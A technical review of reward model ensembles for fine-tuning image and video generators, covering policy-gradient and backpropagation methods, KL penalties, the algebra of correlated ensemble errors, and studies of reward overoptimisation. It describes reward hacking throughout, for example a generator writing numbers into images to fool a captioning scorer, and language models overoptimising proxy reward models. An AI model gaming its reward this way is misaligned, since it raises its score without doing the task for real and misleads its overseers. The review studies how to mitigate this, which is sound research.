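# Reward model ensembles in the fine-tuning of image and video generators: capacity, uncertainty and resistance to exploitation

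## Reward models, fine-tuning and ensembles

Image and video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture or a clip. Developers first train them on large collections of captioned material, so their output resembles that material, including its dull and botched pictures. Developers then fine-tune the generator to bring its output closer to what people like. Human raters cannot judge every image generated during fine-tuning, so developers use a reward model to score the images. This is a second network, usually trained on human preferences. Fine-tuning adjusts the generator to raise its scores.

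A reward model's score only approximates human judgement, and training tends to exploit its errors. The generator may learn to produce images that the reward model rates highly but people do not, which is known as reward hacking or reward overoptimisation. A common remedy is to score each image with several reward models, called an ensemble, instead of one.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model starts from random noise, $x_T$, and removes it in steps, typically 50. At each step the network takes the current noisy image $x_t$, the step number and the prompt $c$, and predicts a slightly cleaner image. The sampler then draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution around that prediction. The last step produces the finished image, $x_0$.

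Flow models, the more common design in recent image and video generators, are trained on straight paths between images and noise. The network receives a mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ of a real image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat the denoising steps as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the choice of the next, less noisy image. The model receives a reward only when the image is finished. This makes the computation easier because the probability that a diffusion model produces a given finished image is hard to calculate, whereas each step is a draw from a known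 Gaussian, whose probability is easy to write down and differentiate.

A flow model does not fit this scheme directly because its steps are deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding fresh noise at every step, which makes each step Gaussian here too, and correcting the velocity to keep the distribution of $x_t$ at each time unchanged.

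### The scores that training raises

Many reward models for images are built on CLIP, which uses one encoder for images and one for text to map a picture and its caption to nearby vectors. BLIP is another vision-language encoder. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) surveys commonly used scores, and most of the entries below follow its account.

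| Score | Underlying model | Human data | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | No preference data | Match between image and prompt |
| LAION Aesthetic | Small predictor on CLIP image vectors | 176,000 image ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10 | Beauty, whatever the prompt |
| PickScore | Fine-tuned CLIP | Choices between images for the same prompt | Overall preference |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | Fine-tuned CLIP | Choices between images, with match to the prompt among the criteria | Overall preference |
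| ImageReward | BLIP | Human preferences | Overall preference |
| VQAScore, UnifiedReward and similar | Large vision-language model | Varies | Match to the prompt, quality, or both |
| Object-detection score | Detector plus a fixed rule | No preference data | Number, colour and position of objects |
| Text-recognition score | Text reader plus a fixed rule | No preference data | Spelling of text in the image |

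People find it easier to choose between two images than to put a number on one, which is why preference models usually learn from pairs. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a,c)-r(b,c))}}$$

Only the difference between two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Reward models also use different scales. A typical HPS value is about 0.27 and a typical PickScore value is about 22, so combining them requires putting them on a common scale first.

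Some scorers built on vision-language models (chat models that accept images) output a number. Others receive a question about the image, and the probability of a particular answer is the score. Black and colleagues use the model LLaVA to describe the image, and the reward is the similarity in meaning between its description and the prompt.

Rule-based scores need no preference data, though they rely on a detector or text reader that is itself a learned model. For counting, Liu and colleagues use $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. An image with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For text rendering, they use $r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}}, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the smallest number of character edits needed to turn the rendered text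 into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the length of the requested text.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in both families: a learned preference model is accurate only on images like those in its training data, while a rule checks only one attribute of the picture.

### Ways of optimising against a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the generator unchanged. It draws n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) includes it as a baseline with n = 16. The pressure on the reward model grows with n, but the selected image is always one that the original generator could have produced.

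In reward-weighted fine-tuning, the generator makes a batch of images and ordinary training continues on that batch, with each image weighted by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$ is a temperature. A cruder version discards every image whose reward is below a threshold and trains on the rest. Either procedure can run for many rounds. Because the method uses only finished images, and their exact probability is intractable, it raises the expected reward only approximately.

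Policy-gradient methods work with the individual denoising steps instead. In denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), Black and colleagues sample images, score them, and move the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

If the raw scores were all positive, this would make every step more likely, only to different degrees. DDPO therefore normalises the scores with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, so that steps leading to a better-than-usual image become more likely and those leading to a worse one less likely. The reward model can be a black box because the update uses only its output.

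Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, replaces the running averages with a comparison inside a group. For each prompt the generator makes G images, and image i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is its score. All denoising steps of image i share this value. The update then raises

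$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over steps and images. Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of the step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the image, and the clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. Liu and colleagues brought GRPO to flow models in 2025. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

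Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, small errors in the scores of nearly equal images can produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality, and so set the direction of training. Four images with scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30 receive advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.220, 0.222, 0.224 and 0.230 give exactly the same advantages. An error of equal size on every image in the group cancels out.

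The last method requires a differentiable reward, which excludes rules that count whole objects or character edits. Clark and colleagues compute how the score changes with the pixels of the finished image and backpropagate that gradient through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. They find it best to backpropagate through only the last step or the last few. An older variant, reward feedback learning (ReFL), stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the clean image in one jump and scores that prediction. Backpropagation needs far fewer images than a policy gradient because it gives the direction in which each pixel should change. It also exposes the reward model's weaknesses more directly, and Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that this makes reward hacking more likely.

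### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Black and colleagues describe a case of reward hacking. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and based the reward on LLaVA's description of the image. The generator began to write the number into the picture without getting better at counting. One image shows eight turtles below the lettering "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA's answers followed the lettering, so the reward rose even though the picture was wrong.

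He and colleagues formally define a proxy reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it scores lower on the true reward than the reference model, which is usually the generator before fine-tuning. This definition concerns the end point of optimisation, but a training run can stop earlier. For each method, Black and colleagues picked by hand the last saved version of the generator before its images began to deteriorate. Liu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" more broadly to include a loss of variety, where different starting noise leads to almost identical pictures.

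The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a flow model with added noise, the penalty at each step reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict, which is cheap to compute. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) credits the penalty with a second benefit besides less reward hacking, namely that the generator forgets less of what it could do before.

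The objective has a known optimum, $p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, which shows the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often and people like them equally well, but the reward model overrates the first by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal generator makes the first image $e^5$, or about 148, times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor falls to 2.7. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) thus limits the damage from a wrong score without correcting the score, but it equally weakens the response to real differences in quality, because the formula does not distinguish them from errors. He and colleagues add that the reference model is itself far from ideal, so staying close to it also has a drawback.

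### Two things called an ensemble

Combining reward models is an attempt to improve the score itself, and the literature uses the word "ensemble" for two different constructions.

In a same-target ensemble, all members are trained to predict the same judgement, such as which of two images people would prefer. They may differ in their random starting weights or their training data. The combined score is usually the mean over the $K$ members, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k(x,c)$.

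A multi-reward sum, $\sum_k w_k r_k(x,c)$, is a weighted sum of scores that measure different things. Clark and colleagues trained one of their models on PickScore, HPS and LAION Aesthetic with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. They tried a few settings and chose these weights by looking at sample images. The weights differ widely because the three gradients have very different sizes. Hong and colleagues trained on HPS together with an object detector and called the pair an ensemble.

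The difference matters because disagreement has a different meaning in each case. If two models of the same preference judgement rank a pair of images in opposite order, at least one of them is wrong about that pair. If PickScore rates a picture highly and a text-recognition score rates it poorly, both may be right, because an attractive picture can contain a misspelt sign. Averaging a same-target ensemble can cancel errors that its members make independently, which a multi-reward sum generally cannot do. The sum helps when an image that exploits one score loses points on another, but it does not penalise defects that none of the scores detects.

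Some combinations fall in between, such as PickScore and HPS, which both estimate overall preference but from different raters and different sets of images. He and colleagues compare the score used for training with scores from LAION Aesthetic and ImageReward, and treat the gap as a sign of uncertainty. But LAION Aesthetic ignores the prompt, so part of the gap comes from a difference in what the models measure.

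Four further terms describe how good a reward signal is. Its capacity is how much of human judgement it can represent. This is usually measured by accuracy on human labels, the share of image pairs in which the image people preferred also has the higher score. For example, a predictor that never receives the prompt cannot represent how well an image matches it, however many ratings it learns from.

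Bias and variance describe a reward model's errors. Suppose a laboratory trains the same reward model many times, each time with new random starting weights and a new sample of rated images. Variance is how much the scores for any one image differ between runs, and bias is the error that remains after averaging those scores over all the runs.

Calibration is the match between estimated uncertainty and actual error. For example, when a well-calibrated preference model gives an 80 per cent probability that people will prefer the first of two images, they prefer it in about 80 per cent of such pairs. An ensemble's uncertainty is often estimated from the spread of its members' scores on one output, and good calibration requires larger errors where the spread is larger. If all the members overrate images with the same defect, their scores on those images will be close together, and the spread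 will be small even though the error is large.

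## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging the scores of five reward models cuts an error made by only one of them to a fifth of its size, but does not reduce an error that all five share. Most errors fall between these cases, so the benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works this out for reward models that score text, and the algebra is the same for images.

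### Quality, offset and error

Let $J$ be the number of members and $a$ an image that the generator makes for the prompt $x$. To put the members' scores on a common scale, Afrin and Shihab shift and rescale them with constants that they fit on separate data. They warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself make them safe to add. The score that member $j$ gives the image then has three parts:

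$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the image. The offset $b_j$ is an error that is the same for every image of that prompt, as when one member scores all pictures of cats too high. The remainder, $e_j$, changes from image to image and averages zero over the images the generator makes for the prompt.

The offset does little harm. It raises all the candidates for a prompt equally, so it cannot change which one best-of-n selection picks, and it cancels when GRPO compares the candidates in a group. The harmful part is $e_j$. Suppose every member adds half a point for saturated colours. The average bonus over all the images goes into the offset. The rest stays in $e_j$, where it is positive for saturated images and negative for muted ones, so it favours the saturated image whenever the two are compared.

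### The variance of the mean

Suppose the members' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The ensemble's error is the mean $\bar e = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j$. Its variance contains $J$ terms equal to $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $J^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

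With independent errors ($\rho = 0$) the variance falls as $1/J$. With identical errors ($\rho = 1$) it does not fall at all. In between, the first term shrinks towards zero as members join, and the second grows towards $\rho\sigma^2$. The same result can be expressed as an effective number of members:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of members with independent errors whose mean would have the same variance. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula when respondents resemble one another. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the formula gives the following values.

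| Members | Variance of the mean error | Effective members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 2.00 |

The first three additional members remove 0.375 of the variance, and the next 96 remove only 0.12. Adding members never brings the variance below 0.5, which two members with independent errors would reach. Lowering the correlation, for instance by giving the members different pretraining, can therefore reduce the variance more than adding members can. If the members are retrainings of one reward model, averaging removes that model's variance but leaves its bias.

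Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for a panel of four text reward models, two built on the encoder DeBERTa and one each on the language models Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. The estimate was about the same for answers from each of two small language models. They measured the errors against a further reward model, and noise in that model's scores looks like error the four share, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

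### Disagreement and shared error

The usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' scores on one image, $D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2$, where $\bar r$ is their mean. The true quality drops out of every difference $r_j - \bar r$, and so does any error that all the members share. If the members also have the same offset for the prompt, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

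The expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to $\sigma^2$, so the expected disagreement equals the variance that averaging removes. For four members with $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it is 0.375. The disagreement does not measure the other 0.625, which remains in the mean.

An ensemble whose members agree can be worse than one whose members disagree. Suppose each member's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_j$ are independent. In one ensemble of four, the common part has variance 0.9 and the individual parts 0.1, so the expected disagreement is 0.075 and the variance of the mean error is 0.925. In a second ensemble of four, the common part has variance 0.1 and the individual parts 0.9. Its members disagree nine times as much, at 0.675, but the variance of its mean error is only 0.325, so a developer who chose the ensemble with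 the more consistent scores would choose the worse one.

Members can also disagree because their offsets differ. If one member shifts its scores for all cat pictures up and another shifts them down, they disagree on every cat picture, although neither offset affects which cat picture scores highest.

These results compare average disagreement with average error. Disagreement could still help identify the images on which a given ensemble is most likely to be wrong, but only if the size of the errors varies between images and disagreement varies with it. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variances and correlations on every image, the disagreement on an image carries no information about the mean error on it.

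A larger ensemble cannot expose the shared part either. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. Take any function $h(x,a)$ that averages zero over the images for a prompt, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

If an image's true quality were higher and the error shared by all ensemble members were lower by the same amount, every score would stay the same. Suppose all five members of an ensemble score a saturated image 0.6 points above a muted one. People may really prefer the saturated image by that much, or they may be indifferent and all five members are making the same mistake. The scores, and everything a developer can compute from them, are identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes human labels, some other outside check on quality, or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

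### What a search can exploit

Variance describes the error on a typical image, but best-of-n favours images with a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage. A search draws $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The overstatement is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality. If the tails of the mean error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected overstatement is at most

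$$\bar b(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\bar b(x)$ is the average offset and the logarithm is natural.

The proof bounds the largest error among the candidates, $M$, which the winner's error cannot exceed. For any positive number $s$, $e^{sM}$ is at most the sum of $e^{s\bar e_k}$ over the $K$ candidates, and the assumption about the tails limits the expected value of each term to $e^{s^2v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\log K}{s} + \frac{sv}{2}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$. The proof does not require the candidates to be independent.

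A second bound limits regret, the difference in true quality between the best candidate and the one the ensemble selects. The selected candidate scores at least as high as the truly best one, so the regret is at most the difference between their errors. The offset cancels in that difference, which is no larger than the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so the expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

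With $K = 32$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the bound on overstatement, leaving the offset aside, is about 2.63 for one member, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for infinitely many. The ensemble therefore allows a wider search at the same level of risk. Four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, so their bound reaches 2.63 at $32^{1.6}$, or 256, candidates. Infinitely many members are equivalent to 2, so their bound reaches 2.63 at $32^2$, or 1,024. A wide enough search cancels the whole benefit of averaging, but it has to be much wider because $\sqrt{\log K}$ grows slowly.

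The bound is loose, so it is a better guide to how the risk grows than to how large it is. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts each. The average largest error reached at most 79 per cent of its bound, the winner's overstatement at most 56 per cent, and regret at most 12 per cent.

The assumption about the tails matters more. A reward model may score most images sensibly but a few strange ones far too high, and a variance measured on ordinary images can miss this. The result also extends to searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions given everything the search has found so far. Fine-tuning a generator can violate that condition, because it moves the generator towards images that the ensemble scores too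 high. A variance measured on the original generator's images may then no longer apply.

### An audit with 31 ensembles

Afrin and Shihab tested selection on text, where the true quality was known. They had SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. An answer counted as 1 if its result was correct and 0 if not. Five reward models scored every answer, so they could compare all 31 ensembles that five models can form. They used 120 problems to fit the combining rules, 80 to estimate the error variance, and the remaining 120 for the test.

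Testing every subset separates the effect of ensemble size from the effect of which models are included. The mean of all five reward models beat the average single model by 0.028 in selected quality, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.003 to 0.058. That is about three more correct answers in 120 problems, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. Averaging reduced overstatement more clearly, by 0.107, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.139.

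Part of that fall is little evidence of better selection, because averaging narrows the range of the scores and so makes the winner's score less extreme even when the winner is the same. Afrin and Shihab found a similar gap in an earlier audit. When they replaced one reward model with the panel of four, overstatement at 32 candidates fell by 33 per cent for one generator and 46 per cent for the other, while regret fell by only 10 and 16 per cent. They did not compare the ensembles problem by problem, so these figures are only descriptive.

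In the audit of subsets, they also compared six ways of using the five scores:

- the single reward model that did best on the fitting problems
- the plain mean
- the minimum
- the mean with a penalty for disagreement
- a mean that gives more weight to members with smaller and less correlated errors
- CARE, a method that tries to model shared errors under assumptions about their structure

No rule clearly beat the plain mean on selected quality. With 32 candidates, the mean chose a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, and the other rules did so for between 9 and 13. Only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The best single model had the lowest count, 9, but the interval for its difference from the mean includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that the ensemble chose better than its best member. On overstatement, the plain mean did better than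 every other rule except the weighted mean, which did about as well.

The evidence covers only one kind of task and one weak generator, which solved just 3 per cent of items, so each comparison depends on a handful of correct answers. It also comes from selecting among a fixed set of answers, with no training against the ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the known answers to set a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

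### A guarantee for training with a KL penalty

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the number of ensemble members $J$ grows, the expected true reward of a model trained on their mean score $R$ approaches what training on the true reward $r^*$ would achieve. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{J}$. The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It also assumes that the members are drawn independently from the same distribution, like separate training runs of one reward model, that their scores are bounded, and that for every output, the average score over all possible training runs equals $r^*$.

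The proof has two steps. The first shows that training on a wrong reward $R$ costs at most

$$C_\beta \cdot \text{sd}(r^*) \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[(R-r^*)^2\big]}$$

in true reward, where $\text{sd}(r^*)$ is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference model's outputs. The second step is the variance calculation with $\rho = 0$: the expected squared error of the mean is $1/J$ times that of one member, and taking the square root gives the rate.

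The constant $C_\beta$ depends heavily on the KL penalty. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, it can be as large as $e^{2B/\beta}/\beta$ in the proof. With $B = 1$, this is about 7.4 for $\beta = 1$ and almost five billion for $\beta = 0.1$. The rate still holds with a weak penalty, but the bound is then far too large to be informative for an ensemble of realistic size.

The third assumption about the members matters most, because it rules out shared error. If the training runs average to some other reward $m$, the same calculation gives

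$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R-r^*\|^2 = \|m-r^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|r_1-m\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square over the reference model's outputs. Only the second term shrinks as members join. A very large ensemble then trains the generator towards the optimum for $m$, errors included. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, and their experiments do not include an ensemble.

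Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that ordinary preference training meets this assumption, since the Bradley–Terry model fits only score differences within a pair. Suppose raters compare photographs only with photographs and paintings only with paintings. A reward model could then add a point to every photograph and subtract one from every painting and still fit every label equally well. The paper makes this argument about text, for example about helpful answers and refusals that raters never compare with each other. The labels don't determine the difference in scores between the two groups, and ensemble members that start from the same pretrained network may well arrive at the same difference.

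In a simple case where ensemble members share some error, averaging their scores reduces the exploited error as much as multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $J_{\text{eff}}$ would. If the images are of equal quality and their mean error is normally distributed with variance $v$, the KL-penalised optimum weights them by $\exp(\bar e/\beta)$. This shifts the average error of the generated images from zero to $v/\beta$, which equals $\sigma^2/(J_{\text{eff}}\,\beta)$. Four members with $\rho = 0.5$ reduce this error as much as a penalty 1.6 times as strong, without weakening the response to real differences in quality as a stronger penalty would. With that correlation, no number of members can reduce the error by more than doubling $\beta$ would.

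### Collapse under a correct reward

Even an ensemble without any error would not stop a generator from losing variety. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that this happens whatever the reward is if the generator is trained only to maximise expected reward. The expected reward is the average reward of all possible images, weighted by how likely the generator is to make each one. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, so the optimal generator puts all the probability on the top-scoring image for the prompt. If the two best images have true qualities of 0.90 and 0.91, it always makes the second, even if people can barely tell them apart. It can make more than one image only if several tie exactly for first place.

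Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking and conclude that it does not come from deficiencies in the reward. That conclusion depends on their using the term to mean a loss of diversity. If the proxy reward is correct, a generator that always makes people's favourite picture has not hacked it in the sense of raising the score while quality falls. The generator lacks variety, which is a property of a set of images, so a reward model that scores one image at a time cannot represent it, and neither can an average of such models.

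Clark and colleagues randomly switched off most of the reward model during training, a technique called dropout, and the generator still collapsed at dropout rates above 95 per cent. Jena and colleagues explain that this happens because the average score over all the random switch-offs is a fixed function of the image, so training on it is ordinary reward maximisation with a new reward. The same argument applies to ensembles, because the mean of $J$ reward models, their minimum, and their mean with a penalty for disagreement are also fixed functions of the image. An ensemble can change which image the generator collapses onto, and may well make it a better one, but it does not prevent the collapse.

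The proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution and is trained to the optimum. Real generators meet neither condition, but Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety when they updated only a small set of added weights. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore by backpropagation and prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images from six different starting noises had little of the original model's variation in pose and background.

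A KL penalty changes the optimum itself. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that makes the two images above equally often, the better one becomes only about 1.1 times as likely as the other. But the right penalty strength is hard to find. In Jena and colleagues' PickScore experiments, Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at a penalty of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took a separate four-hour training run on eight H100 processors.

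Their remedy, annealed importance guidance, is used only when the generator makes an image. The original model controls the early denoising steps, which largely determine which of many possible pictures emerges. The fine-tuned model gradually takes over for the later steps, which add detail. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the resulting images to those from the fine-tuned model alone for both diversity and quality. The method does not change the reward, so developers could combine it with an ensemble.

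An ensemble can still preserve some variety when a KL penalty is in place. In the example with images of equal quality, all the concentration comes from error. The KL divergence from the reference model is $v/(2\beta^2)$, and four members with $\rho = 0.5$ reduce it by the same factor of 1.6.

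## How the members of an ensemble are made to differ

Averaging removes only the errors that members do not share, so the benefit of an ensemble depends on how its members differ. Developers create these differences in five main ways.

| Source of difference | What the members still share | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained network and human labels | One fine-tuning run per member |
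| Resampled training data | Pretrained network and pool of raters | One fine-tuning run per member, on fewer distinct labels |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of the pretraining data, human labels | One pretraining run per member |
| Different architecture or dataset | Possibly overlapping pretraining data and similar tastes among raters | Low if the models already exist, otherwise very high |
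| Perturbation of one model | All or nearly all weights | Extra computation during training |

The experiments below directly compare only the two kinds of seed. The rest of the ordering is an inference from what the members share.

### Fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning one pretrained network several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, produces a full ensemble with the least compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested such ensembles on language models. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same labels with the same settings. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layer, which produces the score.

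Tracking reward hacking through a whole training run with human raters is too expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair, and smaller "proxy" reward models train on those labels. They then optimise a language model against the proxy models and score its answers with the gold model. Reward hacking appears as a falling gold score while the proxy score keeps rising.

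The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the small ones between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The training labels covered 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment Coste and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. They combined the five scores $R_i$ in three ways: the mean $\bar R$, the minimum, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

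$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single member by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, some reward hacking still occurred with the mean, but none was observed with the minimum or the penalised mean.

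Coste and colleagues ran a harder test by training the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that was standard for language models at the time. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

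With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold while the language model trained against their plain mean, but by only about 20 per cent with the disagreement penalty. The plain mean failed because training on it moved the language model towards answers that some members overrated and others did not.

Adding a fourth member brought a noticeable gain, but a fifth usually added little, as expected from the variance formula. Larger reward models and more labels brought further gains beyond those from the ensemble. This is consistent with averaging reducing variance and larger models reducing bias, although the experiment did not measure the two separately.

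The gold-reward design probably makes ensembles look more effective than they would be with human labels. Randomly flipped labels don't bias the members in any particular direction, whereas human raters may share a preference, such as for long answers, that every member learns. If the gold model itself overrates long answers, the design treats those ratings as correct.

### Resampled training data

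Members also differ if each trains on a different sample of the labels. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws examples with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset. A large bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the dataset's distinct examples. BRAID and SEIKO, two methods for fine-tuning diffusion models, use bootstrapped members.

Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data, arguing that training on less data produces worse models. They cited earlier work on ensembles to support this and ran no comparison of their own. With many members, the variance of the mean error approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the members' errors and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of each member. Resampling the data for each member may lower $\rho$, but it raises $\sigma^2$. If $\rho$ falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while $\sigma^2$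 rises from 1 to 1.2, the limit rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and the ensemble gets worse.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) suggests that training reward models on separate data makes some errors visible. They trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of a preference dataset, optimised a language model against one and scored it with the other. Both scores improved, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that both reward models were built on networks with the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the reward hacking.

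### Pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the pretrained network matters. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and which sample of a large text corpus the network trained on. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every size and task. From these they formed "pretrain ensembles" of five models with different pretraining seeds and "finetune ensembles" of five models with the same pretrained network.

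Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preferences. In the third, a reward model checked whether a summary agreed with its source. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data as the ensemble members, judged the results. Because it might share the members' errors, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a chat model that was not trained on the preference data, as a second judge.

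The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. The largest ones had a mean accuracy of 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more when picking the best of many outputs. On the two preference tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models also scored a winner higher if they shared pretraining with the model that picked it. Reward models built on the same pretrained network therefore share errors that their test accuracy does not reveal.

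For Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the selected summary beat one the language model wrote without selection. The win rates below are for the largest reward models, as judged by the larger T5.

| Selected by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of a finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

The pretrain ensemble also had a significant advantage on this task in evaluations by PaLM 2. In the same model's evaluations of the assistant task, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, but single reward models did worse than both.

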